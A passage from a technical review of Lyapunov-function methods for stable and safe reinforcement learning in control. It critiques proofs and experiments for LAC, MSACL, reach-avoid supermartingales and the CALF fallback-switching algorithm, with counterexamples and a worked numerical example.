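with positive constants $K$ and $A$ chosen large enough to outweigh the errors of the networks. The stability proof used the optimal value function as the part of the Lyapunov function that depends on the state. Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021), in *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, found an error in this proof and gave a counterexample. By then the scheme had inspired further work, of which they cite seven papers.

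Along the path of the system with a single action, the value changes at the rate

$$\dot V = -c^* - \nabla V^\top g\,\tilde u - \nabla V^\top g\,K\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{A + \lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

Here $c^*$ is the cost rate under the optimal policy, $\tilde u$ contains the actor's errors, and $\nabla V$ is the gradient of $V$. The first term is the continuous-time version of the value-decrease identity. The proof needed the last term to be negative, and it replaced $\nabla V^\top g$ with an upper bound on its size while keeping the minus sign. But $\nabla V^\top g$ can be negative, which makes the last term positive and pushes the value up. Where $g$ is zero, the term has no effect.

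Since $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is never negative, the robustifying term always pushes in the same direction, whichever side of the target the system is on, so it helps on one side and harms on the other. According to Osinenko and colleagues, the idea came from adaptive control, where the correction is $-Kx$, which changes sign with the state, and where the designer keeps the estimate of $g$ away from zero.

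For their counterexample they chose a system whose value function is known exactly. With $g = 1$ it reads

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + u,$$

with cost rate $x_2^2 + u^2$. The value function is $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and the optimal policy is $u = -x_2$. Under that policy $\dot V = -2x_2^2$, so the value never rises. They then assumed that the actor had learned this policy perfectly and added the robustifying term with $A = 1$. On the line $x_1 = 0$ the rate becomes

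$$\dot V = -2x_2^2\left(1 + \frac{K x_2}{1 + x_2^2}\right).$$

For $K > 2$ this is positive when $x_2$ lies between $\frac{1}{2}(-K - \sqrt{K^2-4})$ and $\frac{1}{2}(-K + \sqrt{K^2-4})$. (The note mistakenly gives 0 as the upper end.) With $K = 2.5$ the value rises for $x_2$ between −2 and −0.5, and with $K = 5$ for $x_2$ between about −4.8 and −0.2. A stronger correction therefore widens the range where the value rises, although the proof required a large $K$.

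A system can converge to its target even if its value function rises in places, so a rising value alone does not show that the system misses. But with $K = 2.5$ the controlled system has a second resting point at $x_1 = -2$, $x_2 = 0$, where the correction exactly balances the pull towards the origin. Linearising the equations there shows that the point is stable, so a system that starts nearby settles 2 units away from the target. Without the correction, the same actor would have brought it to the target.

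Osinenko and colleagues see no simple fix. A bound on the distance between the learned and optimal policies would preserve some of the decrease, but no such bound is available before training. Even a correct robustifying term might need a $K$ so large that the term would overwhelm the policy the agent is trying to learn.

They also found a smaller error in the critic analysis. The 2015 proof treated an equation that holds only under the optimal policy as if it held under any action. It therefore concluded that the critic's weights converge exponentially to their ideal values, but the remaining error depends on the policy controlling the system. Osinenko and colleagues repair this part for systems with random noise by proving a bound which implies that the mean squared error of the weights stays bounded, provided the data are varied enough and the cost, the value function and the dynamics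 do not grow too fast. The theorem also assumes that the fourth moment of the state stays bounded, so some other mechanism has to keep the system under control while the critic learns.

In *A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning*, Yaremenko, Malaniya and Osinenko (2022) conclude that using the value function as a Lyapunov function seems viable only if the learned policy is close to optimal. Their method enforces the Lyapunov decrease condition as a constraint on the critic while the agent runs, whereas other researchers train critics on sampled data to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions.

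## Lyapunov critics trained on sampled data

A designer who already knows a Lyapunov function can restrict the agent to actions that lower it, which guarantees that the agent reaches its goal even while it is learning. Without a known Lyapunov function, the agent can try to learn one from its stored transitions. This approach has produced good controllers, but its guarantees are much weaker than they appear.

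### Restricting the actions in advance

The idea of restricting the actions goes back to *Lyapunov-Constrained Action Sets for Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2001). *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) proved two theorems about it. Let $L$ be a function that is positive outside the goal set, and let $\Delta$ be a positive constant. Suppose every action available outside the goal set either takes the system into the set or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$. Starting from $s_0$, the system then enters the goal set within $L(s_0)/\Delta$ steps, rounded up, because otherwise $L$ would drop to zero or below at a state outside the set. With $L(s_0) = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, it needs at most 20 steps.

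The proof makes no assumption about how the agent chooses among the available actions, so the guarantee holds from the first training run, even if the agent has learned nothing and picks at random. It also limits how long the agent can take to reach the goal, which ordinary convergence does not.

In a random environment, there may be no action that is certain to lower $L$. The second theorem requires $L$ to stay below some bound $U$. At each step outside the goal set, the agent must also have a probability of at least $q$ of choosing an action that, with probability at least $p$, enters the goal set or lowers $L$ by $\Delta$. Each such step therefore succeeds with probability at least $pq$, and $n = \lceil U/\Delta \rceil$ successes in a row are enough to reach the goal set. A block of $n$ steps has a chance of at least $(pq)^n$ of doing this, so the chance of still being outside after $m$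 blocks is at most $(1 - (pq)^n)^m$. With $n = 5$ and $pq = 0.5$, the chance of still being outside after 500 steps is at most 4.2 per cent.

Perkins and Barto tried this on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth. If $\theta$ is the angle from upright, the pendulum's energy is $1 + \cos\theta + \dot\theta^2/2$, which equals 2 when the pendulum balances upright. A pendulum with energy 2 swings up by itself with the motor off, so they took $L$ to be 2 minus the energy. A torque $u$ changes the energy at the rate $\dot\theta u$, so pushing in the direction of motion lowers $L$. They designed two controllers that do this, one at full and one at half strength, and proved that each adds at least a fixed amount of energy in any period of a given length. The agent chose between them once a second.

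They compared this agent with three others that had less help from the Lyapunov function, running each 25 times for 20,000 trials. One action in ten was random in learning trials, and none were in test trials. All trials ended after 900 steps of up to a second each.

| Controllers on offer | First 10 learning trials that reach the goal | First 10 test trials that reach the goal | Longest learning trial | Mean time, last 1,000 test trials |
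|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that raise the energy | 100% | 100% | 34.6 s | 21.0 s |
| The same two and two constant torques | 100% | 96.0% | 80.9 s | 19.8 s |
| Two constant torques | 100% | 82.4% | 171 s | 19.5 s |
| Two constant torques and a balancing controller, with no motor-off phase | 88.4% | 50.4% | timed out | 18.7 s |

The agent in the first row had a guarantee in every trial, but the one in the second row had a guarantee only while it was learning. Half of its random actions raised the energy, so $q$ was at least 0.05 (the paper gives 0.1) and the second theorem applied. In test trials it could keep pushing in one direction forever, and some of its early test trials timed out.

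The restriction also made the trained agent slower. The fastest swing-ups briefly push against the motion so that the pendulum turns round sooner, and the first agent could not do this. It took 12 per cent longer than the fourth agent, which could also keep steering during the final rise.

### The Lyapunov actor-critic

The Lyapunov function for the pendulum comes from physics. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) try to learn one when the equations are unknown. Their theorem replaces the decrease condition, which must hold at every state, with a single inequality about an average.

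Let $c_\pi(s)$ be the expected cost of a step from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. In their stabilisation tasks, this is the expected distance from the target one step later. The theorem asks for a function $L$ and positive constants $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3$ with

$$\alpha_1 c_\pi(s) \le L(s) \le \alpha_2 c_\pi(s), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[L(s') - L(s)\big] \le -\alpha_3\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[c_\pi(s)\big].$$

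Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and $\mu$ describes how often the system visits each state over an infinitely long run. The conclusion is that the expected cost tends to zero from every starting state in some region.

The algorithm that goes with the theorem is the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC). Its critic $L_c(s, a)$ is the squared length of a neural network's output, so it is never negative. The agent trains the critic on stored transitions by minimising the squared difference from a target, which is either the discounted value function or the sum of the costs over the next $N$ steps. The policy then minimises

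$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_c(s', a') - L_c(s, a) + \alpha_3 c\big]$$

plus a term that keeps the actions varied, where $a'$ is the current policy's action in $s'$. If the average in this formula is positive, the sampled decrease condition fails and the algorithm raises the multiplier $\lambda$, which gives the condition more weight in the next update. If the average is negative, the algorithm lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero. Training stops when the sampled condition holds.

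The theorem applies only to the finished policy. Nothing restricts the agent's actions during training, so a robot may miss its target in every training episode. Even for the finished policy, the algorithm does not quite match the theorem, because the theorem averages over states that this policy visits, while the stored transitions also come from earlier policies.

Han and colleagues trained LAC ten times on each of several simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, walking with a four-legged robot and controlling a gene network, and it converged in all of them. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without a Lyapunov condition, sometimes failed on the gene networks. In tests from 20 random starts, LAC brought the gene networks to their reference signal every time, while under SAC they diverged or kept oscillating. On the cart task, policies trained with a short horizon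 $N$ in the critic's target withstood sudden pushes better than those trained with a long one.

### What an average decrease shows

Consider the average change in $L$ over the first $T$ steps. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\mathbb{E}L(S_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}L(S_t)\big) = \frac{\mathbb{E}L(S_T) - \mathbb{E}L(S_0)}{T}.$$

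Since $L$ is never negative, the right-hand side is at least $-\mathbb{E}L(S_0)/T$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows. The long-run average change in $L$ therefore cannot be negative. But the theorem requires it to be at most $-\alpha_3$ times the long-run average cost. Since the cost is never negative, both averages must be zero. Han and colleagues assume that the distribution of states converges over time, so the expected cost at step $t$ also tends to zero.

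This argument proves the conclusion, but it also shows that $L$ contributes little. The averaged condition holds exactly when the long-run cost is zero, which is what the theorem is meant to establish. Any other function within the same kind of bounds, including $c_\pi$ itself, would satisfy the condition exactly when $L$ does. Checking the condition therefore requires knowing where the path ends up, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function lets one deduce this from single steps.

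On finite data, a negative average change in $L$ mostly reflects the difference between its first and last values. Suppose $L$ starts at 10 in each of ten runs of 100 steps. If it ends at 0 in nine runs and at 50 in the tenth, the average change is −0.05 per step, even though the robot drives away from its target in one of the ten runs. Within each run, $L$ may also rise at many states, as long as it falls by more at others, so the average doesn't identify any state at which the policy makes progress.

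The proof has two further weaknesses. It assumes that the probability density of the state always stays below a fixed bound, but if a system settles at a point, its density there grows without limit. For stabilisation tasks, the assumption therefore rules out the outcome the theorem is meant to guarantee. The last step also extends the result from the average over starting states to every start, on the grounds that each has positive density. A single point has probability zero under a density, so the argument covers almost all starts but can miss exceptional ones, such as a pendulum balanced exactly on the wrong side.

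### Penalising each increase

An average allows a fall at one state to make up for a rise at another. A loss that penalises every sampled rise separately removes this possibility. Chang and Gao used such a loss in 2021 in an algorithm called POLYC, which could learn only from data that the current policy had just produced. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, made it possible to reuse older data by letting the Lyapunov function depend on the action as well as the state. Their loss is

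$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, -L(s,a)) + \max(0, \dot L + \mu)\big] + L(s_G, \pi(s_G))^2, \qquad \dot L = \frac{L(s', \pi(s')) - L(s, a)}{\Delta t},$$

where $s_G$ is the goal state, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\mu$ is now a minimum rate of decrease. The stored action $a$ may come from an old policy, but the formula evaluates the next state under the current one. The policy's own loss includes the same penalty on $\dot L + \mu$, so the Lyapunov function influences training only where it fails to fall fast enough.

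Gill and Constantiescu suggest training with a positive $\mu$ and then certifying stability with $\mu = 0$, since no function can keep decreasing at the goal. But when $\mu = 0$, a function that is zero everywhere has zero loss for any policy. A small loss with $\mu = 0$ is therefore a certificate only if $L$ is also known to be positive away from the goal, and even then it covers only the sampled transitions.

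They added their loss to SAC and to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard algorithm. On a pendulum task with ten random seeds, their version of SAC reached the highest reward in the fewest steps. Its Lyapunov function violated the decrease condition at some points along the simulated paths, but at fewer than those of LAC and POLYC. On a simulated quadrotor with a 13-dimensional state, their version of PPO learned faster than POLYC and reached about the same reward. They have not tested the method on a physical robot, and they write that it "currently lacks theoretical support".

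A method from December 2025 compares states many steps apart. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, train a separate Lyapunov network $V$ with two requirements: $V(x)$ should lie between $\lVert x \rVert^2$ and $2\lVert x \rVert^2$, and it should fall by at least 15 per cent per step. Together these imply

$$\lVert x_{t+k} \rVert \le \sqrt{2} \cdot 0.85^{k/2}\, \lVert x_t \rVert,$$

so after 19 steps the system must have covered about 70 per cent of the distance to its target. For each stored stretch of a path, the algorithm checks whether the state really approached the target this fast. If it did, the loss penalises $V$ for falling too slowly. If it did not, the loss penalises $V$ for falling at the required rate, which would suggest progress where there was none. The policy update then favours actions after which $V$ falls faster than required.

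Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on six simulated tasks, kept the policy with the highest reward and tested it from 100 fixed starting states. The table gives the percentage of test runs that came within 0.01 of the target.

| Task | MSACL | SAC | LAC | PPO | POLYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pendulum | 98 | 74 | 78 | 0 | 69 |
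| Ducted fan | 100 | 95 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Two-link robot arm | 100 | 67 | 100 | 48 | 60 |
| Car following a path | 99 | 85 | 17 | 85 | 90 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These differences are large, especially for the quadrotor, but they depend on the length of the stretches. With stretches of 1 or 5 steps, MSACL's quadrotor never came within 0.2 of its target, while with 15 or 20 it always came within 0.01. The length apparently varied by task, since the main results for the fan and the car match those for 10 steps, and the quadrotor's nearly match those for 20.

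The percentages include every run that reached the goal, even if the system later left it. The quadrotor first came within 0.01 of the goal after about 50 steps on average, but spent only about 620 of the remaining 950 steps that close. Choosing the best of five policies also hides how often training fails. If the starts had been drawn at random, 100 successes out of 100 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

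Zhang and colleagues state that MSACL has no formal stability guarantee. Like LAC, it does not prevent the agent from failing during training. Kushwaha and Biron list the validity of learned certificates as the main open problem for Lyapunov methods, because networks only approximate the functions they represent and the states a policy visits change as it learns.

### Confidence from a finite sample

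The theorem behind LAC needs infinitely many samples. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, tried to replace them with $M$ runs of $T$ steps each. The cost $c(s)$ is now the squared distance from the target, capped at a value $\bar c$, and $L$ again lies between $\alpha_1 c$ and $\alpha_2 c$. For each transition they compute

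$$\Delta L = L(s') - L(s) + \alpha_3 c(s).$$

If the average of $\Delta L$ over all the data is at most $-\varepsilon$ and the runs are long enough, the theorem declares the system stable with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-2M\left(\frac{\varepsilon - 2T^{\kappa-1} b_1}{b_2}\right)^2\right), \qquad b_1 = (\alpha_2 + \alpha_3)\bar c, \quad b_2 = (2\alpha_2 + \alpha_3)\bar c.$$

"Stable" means that the expected squared distance tends to zero, and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles.

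This probability is over the random draw of the $M$ runs. A given policy is either stable or not, and the bound is meant to limit how often an unstable one passes the test by luck. A value of 0.95 therefore does not mean that the robot reaches its target in 95 per cent of its trips. The proof assumes that the policy and $L$ are fixed before the runs. But the paper's algorithm, L-REINFORCE, trains and tests repeatedly until the test succeeds, which gives unstable policies many chances to pass.

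A more basic problem is that no data can satisfy the theorem's conditions. The sum of $\Delta L$ over a run telescopes, so its average is at least $-L(s_1)/T$, where $s_1$ is the first state, and therefore at least $-\alpha_2 \bar c/T$. The average can reach $-\varepsilon$ only if $T$ is at most $\alpha_2 \bar c/\varepsilon$. But the theorem also requires $T^{1-\kappa} \ge b_1/\varepsilon$, so $T$ must be at least $(\alpha_2 + \alpha_3)\bar c/\varepsilon$, which exceeds that upper limit. In the paper's experiment, $T$ is 250, while the second condition requires at least 150,000 steps.

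More data would not help, because the long-run average of $\Delta L$ equals $\alpha_3$ times the long-run cost. This average is never negative, and it is zero only if the long-run cost is exactly zero. With a finite sample, we can show with high confidence that an average cost is below 0.1, but we cannot distinguish zero from a tiny positive number. A workable finite-sample theorem would have to guarantee that the system stays close to its target on average, rather than that it converges.

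L-REINFORCE may still be a useful algorithm. When the condition is summed over a run, $L$ remains only at the first and last states, so the policy in effect minimises $\alpha_3 \sum_t c(s_t) + L(s_{T+1})$. Han and colleagues point out that with $L = c$ and $\alpha_3 = 1$, this is essentially REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that minimises total cost. In a simulated cart-and-pole task with 20 runs per update, L-REINFORCE settled both the cart and the pole from several starting positions. Under REINFORCE, the cart did not settle and the pole kept oscillating.

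### Checking every state

The alternative is to keep requiring the decrease condition at every state and verify it by computation. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) do this for systems that should reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one. They train a network $V$, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, to satisfy four conditions for a chosen probability $p$ below 1.

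| States | Condition |
|---|---|
| All | $V(x) \ge 0$ |
| Starting states | $V(x) \le 1$ |
| Unsafe states | $V(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ |
| States outside the target with $V(x) \le 1/(1-p)$ | $\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \le V(x) - \varepsilon$ for a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ |

For $p = 0.95$, $V$ must be at least 20 in the unsafe region, so it has to rise at least twentyfold before the system gets there. A standard result on supermartingales (random quantities whose expected next value never exceeds the current one) shows that this happens in at most one run in 20. In the remaining runs, the system must enter the target, because $V$ is never negative and so cannot keep falling by $\varepsilon$ on average forever. The probability of 0.95 is over the random disturbances during a run, and it applies to every starting state.

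To verify these conditions, the designer needs three things that a model-free agent lacks:

- **A model.** Computing $\mathbb{E}[V(x')]$ requires the system's equations and the probability distribution of the disturbances.
- **Lipschitz constants.** A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change between neighbouring points. Suppose the margin by which a condition holds changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.005 of a grid point. A margin of 0.05 at every grid point then proves the condition everywhere in between.
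- **A bounded region.** A finite grid cannot cover an unbounded space.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. With 200 cells along each axis, a two-dimensional system has 40,000 cells, but Gill and Constantiescu's 13-dimensional quadrotor would have about $8 \times 10^{29}$. Some methods use boxes instead of points. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) trains a certificate on samples, then verifies it by computing guaranteed bounds on the network's output over boxes of states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller together with the certificate, so a violated condition shows how the controller has to change.

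A verified certificate covers only the finished policy, so it does not rule out failures during training. But the designer needs a model anyway, and can use it to train the policy in simulation, where failures do no damage. Whether the guarantee holds on the real system then depends on how accurate the model is.

Reinforcement learning might at least supply the candidate for such a check. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable value function of a policy that is certain to succeed is a certificate. In the simplest case, each step costs 1 outside the goal set and 0 inside it. The discounted value then falls in expectation at every state outside the goal set, for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Discounting does not cause its usual problem here, because no later cost can exceed the current cost of 1.

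The decrease can be tiny. If the goal is at most $\bar H$ steps away on average from any state, the guaranteed decrease per step is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\bar H - 1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.0037 for $\bar H = 100$ and about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for $\bar H = 1{,}000$, while the value can approach 100. A small error in a learned critic could easily hide such a decrease. Abate and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on a small grid world, where they could compute the values exactly and check every state.

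### Limits on accumulated cost

Lyapunov functions also appear in reinforcement learning for a purpose other than reaching a goal. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has to keep a second cost $d$, such as the time a robot spends in a flower bed, below a limit $d_0$ on average. Their Lyapunov function satisfies

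$$d(s) + \mathbb{E}[L(s')] \le L(s) \quad \text{at every state}, \qquad L(s_0) \le d_0.$$

Adding up the first inequality along a run shows that the expected total of $d$ is at most $L(s_0)$, and so at most $d_0$. Each inequality involves only one state and is linear in that state's action probabilities, so the algorithm can enforce it at every policy update. The limit therefore applies during training as well as afterwards, although when $L$ is estimated from data, the limit is only as reliable as the estimates.

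Han and colleagues noted in 2020 that the method does not address stability. Žikelić and colleagues add that limiting an average is a weak safeguard when a single failure is catastrophic. For example, a limit of one collision per run on average allows 100 collisions in one run out of 100.

In *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023) train the policy on sampled data with a Lyapunov condition for stability and barrier conditions for safety. They add a backup controller for cases where no action from the learned controller satisfies all of these conditions. CALF also relies on a second controller, but uses it whenever the critic fails to decrease.

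## The critic-as-Lyapunov-function algorithm

CALF needs a second controller because the conditions it places on the critic can become impossible to satisfy mid-episode. Suppose the critic's value was 4 at the last successful update, has to fall by at least 0.5, and must never be lower than $0.1\lVert s \rVert^2$. If a bad action takes the system 6 units away from the target, the critic's value there has to be at most 3.5 and at least 3.6, which no critic can satisfy. Even when the two limits are compatible, the network may not be flexible enough to meet them, or the training step may stop before it does.

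In each of these cases the agent still has to send a command to the motors, so in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, Osinenko and colleagues rely on a fallback policy, which a designer can build with standard control engineering methods. The fallback may be slow or wasteful, but it has to reach the goal from wherever the learned policy has left the system. On the TurtleBot, Yaremenko and colleagues use a simple parking controller that sets the speed in metres per second to 0.2 times the distance from the target in metres and computes the turning rate from two angles.

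### Why free switching can fail

A system that switches back and forth between two controllers may never reach the goal, even if each controller reaches it when used alone.

For example, let the state be a pair of numbers $(x, y)$ with the origin as the target, and let the action set the next state directly. Controller A moves the system from $(x, y)$ to $(2y, 0)$, and controller B moves it to $(0, 2x)$. Each of them, used alone, reaches the origin from any state in at most two steps. From $(1, 1)$, for instance, A goes to $(2, 0)$ and then to $(0, 0)$. But if B and A take turns, the state grows fourfold every two steps:

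| Step | Controller used | State | $V_A = x^2 + 5y^2$ | $V_B = 5x^2 + y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (1, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | B | (0, 2) | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | A | (4, 0) | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | B | (0, 8) | 320 | 64 |
| 4 | A | (16, 0) | 256 | 1,280 |

$V_A$ and $V_B$ are Lyapunov functions for controllers A and B, respectively. Each falls whenever its own controller acts, but the other controller then raises it by much more than it fell. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) describes a switched system of this kind, in which every matrix is stable on its own but the state can grow by a factor of at least 2 per step on average, the same rate as here.

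Testing a few regular switching schedules would not rule out instability. For linear systems in two dimensions, checking constant and periodic schedules is enough, because the most destabilizing schedules are of those two kinds. But *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a system whose most destabilizing schedules never repeat exactly.

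CALF makes switching safe by limiting how often the learned policy can regain control. Each time, the critic must fall by a fixed amount below its stored value, and because it can never be negative, this can happen only finitely often. CALF cannot rely on a single function that decreases under both controllers, because nobody knows whether its learned policy reaches the goal.

### The algorithm step by step

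The designer supplies the fallback policy $\pi_0$, the decrease threshold $\nu > 0$ and two constants $C_{\text{low}} < C_{\text{up}}$. At the start, the agent takes the fallback action $a_0 = \pi_0(s_0)$ and needs initial weights $w_0$ that satisfy

$$C_{\text{low}}\lVert s_0 \rVert^2 \le \hat Q^{w_0}(s_0, a_0) \le C_{\text{up}}\lVert s_0 \rVert^2.$$

It stores the state, the action and the weights as $s^\dagger$, $a^\dagger$ and $w^\dagger$. The stored value is $\hat Q^\dagger = \hat Q^{w^\dagger}(s^\dagger, a^\dagger)$. The agent then repeats the following steps:

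1. It executes the action $a_{t-1}$ and observes the new state $s_t$.
2. It proposes the action $a^*$ that has the lowest value in $s_t$ according to the stored critic $\hat Q^{w^\dagger}$.
3. It looks for new weights $w$ that minimise the critic's training loss subject to
$$\hat Q^w(s_t, a_t) \le \hat Q^\dagger - \nu, \qquad C_{\text{low}}\lVert s_t \rVert^2 \le \hat Q^w(s_t, a_t) \le C_{\text{up}}\lVert s_t \rVert^2.$$
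4. If it finds such weights, it stores them together with $s_t$ and $a^*$.
5. If it finds none, it leaves all three stored items unchanged and sets $a_t = \pi_0(s_t)$.

Step 3 of the published listing tests an action $a_t$ before the listing has assigned it a value, and nothing sets $a_t$ to the proposed action after a success. The natural reading is that $a_t = a^*$ from step 2 onwards, and that the fallback action replaces it only after a failure. The agent-design paper by Osinenko and colleagues supports this reading, because its action-value listing draws $a_t$ from the learned policy before the test and stores that same action after a success. After a failure, however, that listing switches to the fallback policy without drawing a new action, so taken literally it would still execute the learned policy's action.

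The agent must test, store and execute the same action. If it tested one action and stored another, the new stored value could be higher than the value that passed the test, and $\nu$ would no longer be guaranteed to decrease. The same applies when the agent explores by taking a random action instead of the greedy one.

For the training loss, Osinenko and colleagues suggest

$$\sum_k \big(\hat Q^w(s_k, a_k) - c(s_k, a_k) - \hat Q^{w^\dagger}(s_{k+1}, a_{k+1})\big)^2 + \alpha^{-2}\lVert w - w^\dagger \rVert^2,$$

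where the sum runs over stored transitions and the last term keeps the weights from moving too far in one update. This is essentially the loss of SARSA, a classic algorithm that evaluates the policy the agent is actually following. The designer can replace it with another loss, add a separate actor network or change the exploration rule. These choices affect how well the agent learns, but the goal-reaching theorem holds for all of them.

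The constraints are much weaker than the conditions on a Lyapunov function, which apply at every state. They compare the critic's value for a single state and action with one stored number. The system has already reached that state, so the agent doesn't need a model to check them. When the constraints hold, the agent may therefore take one more learned action without any evidence about where that action leads. If the action turns out badly, the agent detects this at the next step, and the fallback policy takes over.

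While the fallback policy is in control, the agent keeps recording transitions and retries the critic update at every step. Yaremenko and colleagues argue that this lets the critic learn from the fallback policy. If the fallback policy takes $N$ steps to get from the stored state to the next successful update, the critic can learn that the cost from the stored state is at most the cost of those steps plus the value at the new state. In later episodes, the agent can look for lower-cost actions.

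### A worked example

Suppose the state is a single number $x$ with the target at 0, and let $C_{\text{low}} = 0.1$, $C_{\text{up}} = 10$ and $\nu = 0.5$. The critic is $w x^2$ with one adjustable weight $w$, so the two bounds keep $w$ between 0.1 and 10. A real critic would also depend on the action, but here we assume which state the learned policy leads to. The stored value is 4 at $x = 2$, so $w = 1$. The fallback policy multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step.

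The next update requires a value between $0.1x^2$ and 3.5, so it can succeed wherever $0.1x^2 \le 3.5$, or up to a distance of about 5.9 from the target. The system starts at a distance of 2, so it can move to almost three times that distance from the target and still pass the test.

| Step | $x$ | Allowed values | Critic's value | $w$ | Result | Stored value | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
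| 0 | 2 | | 4 | 1 | | 4 | learned |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.23 to 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.42 | success | 3.2 | learned |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.29 | success | 2.6 | learned |
| 3 | 5 | none | | | failure | 2.6 | fallback |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2.03 to 2.1 | not found | | failure | 2.6 | fallback |
| 5 | 4.05 | 1.64 to 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.12 | success | 2.0 | learned |

At step 1 the system has moved nearer to the target and the update succeeds. At step 2 it has moved away, to twice its previous distance, and the update succeeds again. At step 3 the value would have to be at least 2.5 and at most 2.1, so the fallback policy takes over. At step 4 suitable weights exist, but only for $w$ between 0.1 and 0.104, and we assume that the training step misses this range. At step 5 the range is wider and the learned policy regains control.

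Over these five steps the stored value halves, while the distance from the target doubles. This is possible because the agent refits the critic at each success, so the function that has to decrease changes over time. We can split the change in the stored value into two parts:

$$\hat Q^{w}(s_t, a_t) - \hat Q^\dagger = \underbrace{\hat Q^{w}(s_t, a_t) - \hat Q^{w}(s^\dagger, a^\dagger)}_{\text{movement}} + \underbrace{\hat Q^{w}(s^\dagger, a^\dagger) - \hat Q^{w^\dagger}(s^\dagger, a^\dagger)}_{\text{refitting}}.$$

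Between steps 1 and 2, the movement from 1.5 to 3 raises the value by 1.95 and refitting lowers it by 2.55, so the total change is −0.6, which passes the test. With the old weight of 1.42, the value at $x = 3$ would have been 12.8. CALF constrains only the sum, so passing the test doesn't show that the system has made progress towards its target, because the decrease may come only from refitting the critic to give lower values.

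Yaremenko and colleagues call the critic in their 2022 framework a time-varying Lyapunov function. In the TurtleBot experiments, the critic has the form $w_1 x + w_2 y + w_3\vartheta$, where $\vartheta$ is the heading. No fixed set of weights makes this an ordinary Lyapunov function, because it is negative for half of all states unless the weights are all zero. CALF can still use it because the agent only needs weights that give a suitable value at the current state.

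### What the three constants do

The lower bound limits how far from the target an update can succeed. The limit is

$$\lVert s \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{\hat Q^\dagger - \nu}{C_{\text{low}}}},$$

and it shrinks with every success. In the example it falls from 5.9 to 5.2, 4.6 and 3.9. With $C_{\text{low}} = 1$ instead of 0.1, it would have been 1.9 at the start, and the success at $x = 3$ would have been impossible. The bound does not limit where a learned action can take the system, as the jump to $x = 5$ shows. It only ensures that the fallback policy takes over if the system has gone too far.

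The upper bound limits the critic's initial value and therefore the number of successes possible in an episode. In the example, the initial value at $x = 2$ can be at most 40. The bound also keeps the critic's value low near the target. After a success at $x = 0.2$, the stored value is at most 0.4. Another success would require a negative value, so the fallback policy stays in control for the rest of the episode.

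Osinenko and colleagues remark in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* that the critic cannot succeed where $C_{\text{up}}\lVert s \rVert^2 \le \nu$, which here means within about 0.22 of the target. This is correct for an episode that starts there, but if the system arrives there with a stored value of 4, the critic can succeed once more. They also suggest switching the learned policy off inside a chosen region around the goal. Apart from this option, the algorithm does not require the location of the goal set.

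An upper bound that is too low can exclude the correct critic. The TurtleBot starts at $\lVert s \rVert^2 = 2$, so $C_{\text{up}} = 1{,}000$ allows a value of at most 2,000 there. The cost per step is about 100 times the squared distance. Even if the robot could drive straight to the target at full speed, its total cost would be about 4,400, so an exact undiscounted critic would exceed the bound. Yaremenko and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces the cost of the same drive to about 1,500. This fits within the bound, but discounted values can rise on the way to the goal, and either refitting must hide any such rise or the fallback policy must handle it.

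The threshold $\nu$ sets the minimum decrease per success. A large $\nu$ uses up the stored value quickly, so the fallback policy takes over early. A small $\nu$ gives the agent more freedom, but in the worst case the agent can take longer to reach the goal. An exact undiscounted value function falls by the cost incurred, so it can pass the decrease test whenever the cost since the last success is at least $\nu$. On the TurtleBot, $\nu$ is one millionth, far below the cost of a typical step.

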